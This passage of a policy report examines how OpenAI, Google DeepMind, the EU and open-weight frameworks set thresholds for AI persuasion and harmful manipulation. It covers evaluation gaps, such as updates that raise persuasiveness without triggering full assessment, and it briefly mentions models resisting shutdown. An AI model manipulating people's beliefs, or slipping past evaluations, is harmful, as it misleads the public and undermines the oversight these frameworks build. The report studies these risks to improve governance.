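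Whether misinformation reaches that limit depends on its context, severity and spread. A false statement matters less in a novel than in legal work or on a social media platform. Irreversible harm counts as more severe. To measure spread, Raman and colleagues point to the Breakout Scale, whose six levels run from a story confined to one community on one platform to one that triggers a policy response. By these measures, a false leaflet about water meters that stayed in one town would rank low, even though a model could use the same ability to write a dangerous leaflet about a vaccine.

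The proposed responses are also milder. Foundational abilities may not warrant stalling a model, so regulators could instead keep it out of sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, or require developers to add safeguards whenever the risk rises substantially.

This approach fits a general ability better, but the limit may take effect too late. Raman and colleagues want developers to prevent intolerable harm before it happens, yet nobody can measure how far a falsehood has spread until it is spreading. The number of people using a platform gives some warning, but it doesn't show whether a model's text will cause harm. One of their sample thresholds for deliberate misuse leaves the numbers blank, with reach rising by "x%" and engagement passing "y%". Other measures they suggest, such as a 95% reliability score for a medical product, concern accuracy, so they would help more with unintended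 errors than with falsehoods that a user requests.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria because the framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions.

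As of the April 2025 version of its risk framework, OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supports work on recording where content came from. OpenAI did not argue that persuasion is inseparable from general ability, so this approach is not evidence for that view. Later versions may treat persuasion differently.

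An ability goes on OpenAI's tracked list only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria below. OpenAI did not go through them one by one for persuasion, but the experiments on persuasion give some indication of whether it meets them.

| OpenAI's criterion | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible path to severe harm | Probably, for example if many people refuse a vaccine in a pandemic |
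| Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: they measure changes in opinion, not what people do afterwards |
| The harm would be severe | Possibly, but it would be hard to trace to a model |
| It was not possible with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Not for leaflets, but probably for millions of simultaneous conversations |
| The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy | Often not: most of the effect on opinion faded within months, and corrections worked, but an election is hard to rerun |

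Persuasion fits the last criterion worst. Whether it can be severe enough depends partly on what counts as harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts placed false information among the five most severe if organisations carried on as usual. Another of the five, dangerous capabilities, included persuasion and manipulation. But the survey's scale counted damage to democracy as well as deaths and money, and OpenAI's definition doesn't mention democracy.

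The survey also gives some support to managing false information by ordinary means. Even assuming practical safeguards were in place, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and false information was not one of them. These figures are averages of the experts' personal judgements.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change, including from Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who said AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue". The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, its term for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. This seems the stronger objection, because making persuasion a Research Category would have committed OpenAI to studying the threat and improving its tests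 without requiring a halt. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into the Research Categories in the same update.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model. The misuse must also be reasonably likely to add harm on a severe scale. The definition combines an ability with its likely consequences, and it doesn't put a number on "substantially".

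Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes early warning tests, with alert levels meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. If a model does reach it, the company develops safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identities. The company can still release a very persuasive model externally, but it first reviews a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

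Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) kept the manipulation threshold and added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner. This tier covers weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. A lower tier would be particularly useful for an ability that rises gradually, and Google DeepMind may add more tracked capability levels later.

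According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google has built new manipulation tests that include human participants. Akbulut and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Gemini 3 Pro shows how hard it is to choose what such tests should measure. In the experiment's discussions of public policy, an alert based on counting manipulative techniques would have gone off even though persuasion did not rise significantly.

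The rules for retesting leave another gap. To decide whether an updated model needs a full assessment, Google DeepMind looks at features such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of the early warning tests, but it doesn't have to. An update that made a model much more persuasive without raising its general scores might not trigger a full assessment.

Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. If similar models are available with few safeguards, it may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but Raman and colleagues warn that when each new model is compared with existing ones, each release makes the next seem more acceptable. OpenAI's biology threshold partly avoids this problem by using 2021 as a fixed baseline.

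The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. Under its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, providers were to set out when they would stop developing or deploying a model because their safeguards were insufficient. For manipulation, a provider would have to decide in advance how much risk is too much. The EU's AI Act also includes a model's reach among its criteria for systemic risk, such as whether at least 10,000 business users will have access to it. Reach is a sensible criterion for persuasion because popular chatbots have large audiences.

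### Limiting the ability or limiting the increase

People who would rather govern use and outcomes can argue that persuasion depends closely on basic writing skill, which many models already have. A strict limit would burden honest users, while a propagandist could keep using an older model. Evidence from DC Weekly also suggests that propagandists do not always need better text.

The argument for thresholds is that later training can produce sudden gains, such as the 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o or the smaller gain from adding a reward model. The AI's lead over elite debaters in 2026 also makes it harder to argue that models offer nothing new.

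Both arguments can be right, because one is about an ability that every good writing model has and the other is about additions to it. Although a developer can't easily remove the ability, it can choose not to release an addition. A company could therefore set a threshold for how much persuasiveness increases between versions. If a new version were much more persuasive but scored about the same on general tests, the company would hold it back and find out why, though users might have to wait for other improvements from the same training.

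Such a jump is large enough to measure. A standard approximation for comparing two versions is:

participants per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of opinion changes ÷ difference to detect)²

If the standard deviation were 20 points, a figure assumed for illustration, a company would need about 520 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 3.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 6,400 people per version. A company could run the smaller test for a major update, but probably not the larger one for every minor change.

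Small gains could also add up. Ten updates that each added 1 point might all pass a test that measured only sudden jumps, so the company would also have to compare each version with a fixed earlier model. It would need to test several prompts and long conversations, or the result might depend more on the test than on the model.

### Thresholds for open-weight models

Governing how a model is used requires a company that can enforce the rules. Casper and colleagues explain that no company can reliably do this for open-weight models, so most of the decisions have to come before release.

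*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes persuasion in those decisions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It takes its "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings from a companion framework. These lines cover large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, as well as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

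Tse and colleagues judge how close a model is to a red line by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. They want developers to set more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for models that stay under a company's control. In particular, they point out that a company can add a hidden watermark to text from its own service, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out, which makes a persuasion campaign harder to trace.

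A low trigger is practical for virology, since a developer can filter the training data and release a model that keeps its other abilities. For persuasion, a low trigger would block the release of almost any model that writes well. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because running and modifying those models takes expensive computing. This is less reassuring for persuasion, because much smaller models can persuade well.

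A high trigger could miss abilities that users add after downloading a model. Raman and colleagues recommend that testers try foreseeable changes, such as fine-tuning, before judging a model that developers plan to release openly. For persuasion, testers should probably try adding a reward model too. In the British experiments, testing the smaller Llama model without the researchers' reward model would have missed about a third of the effect it had with it.
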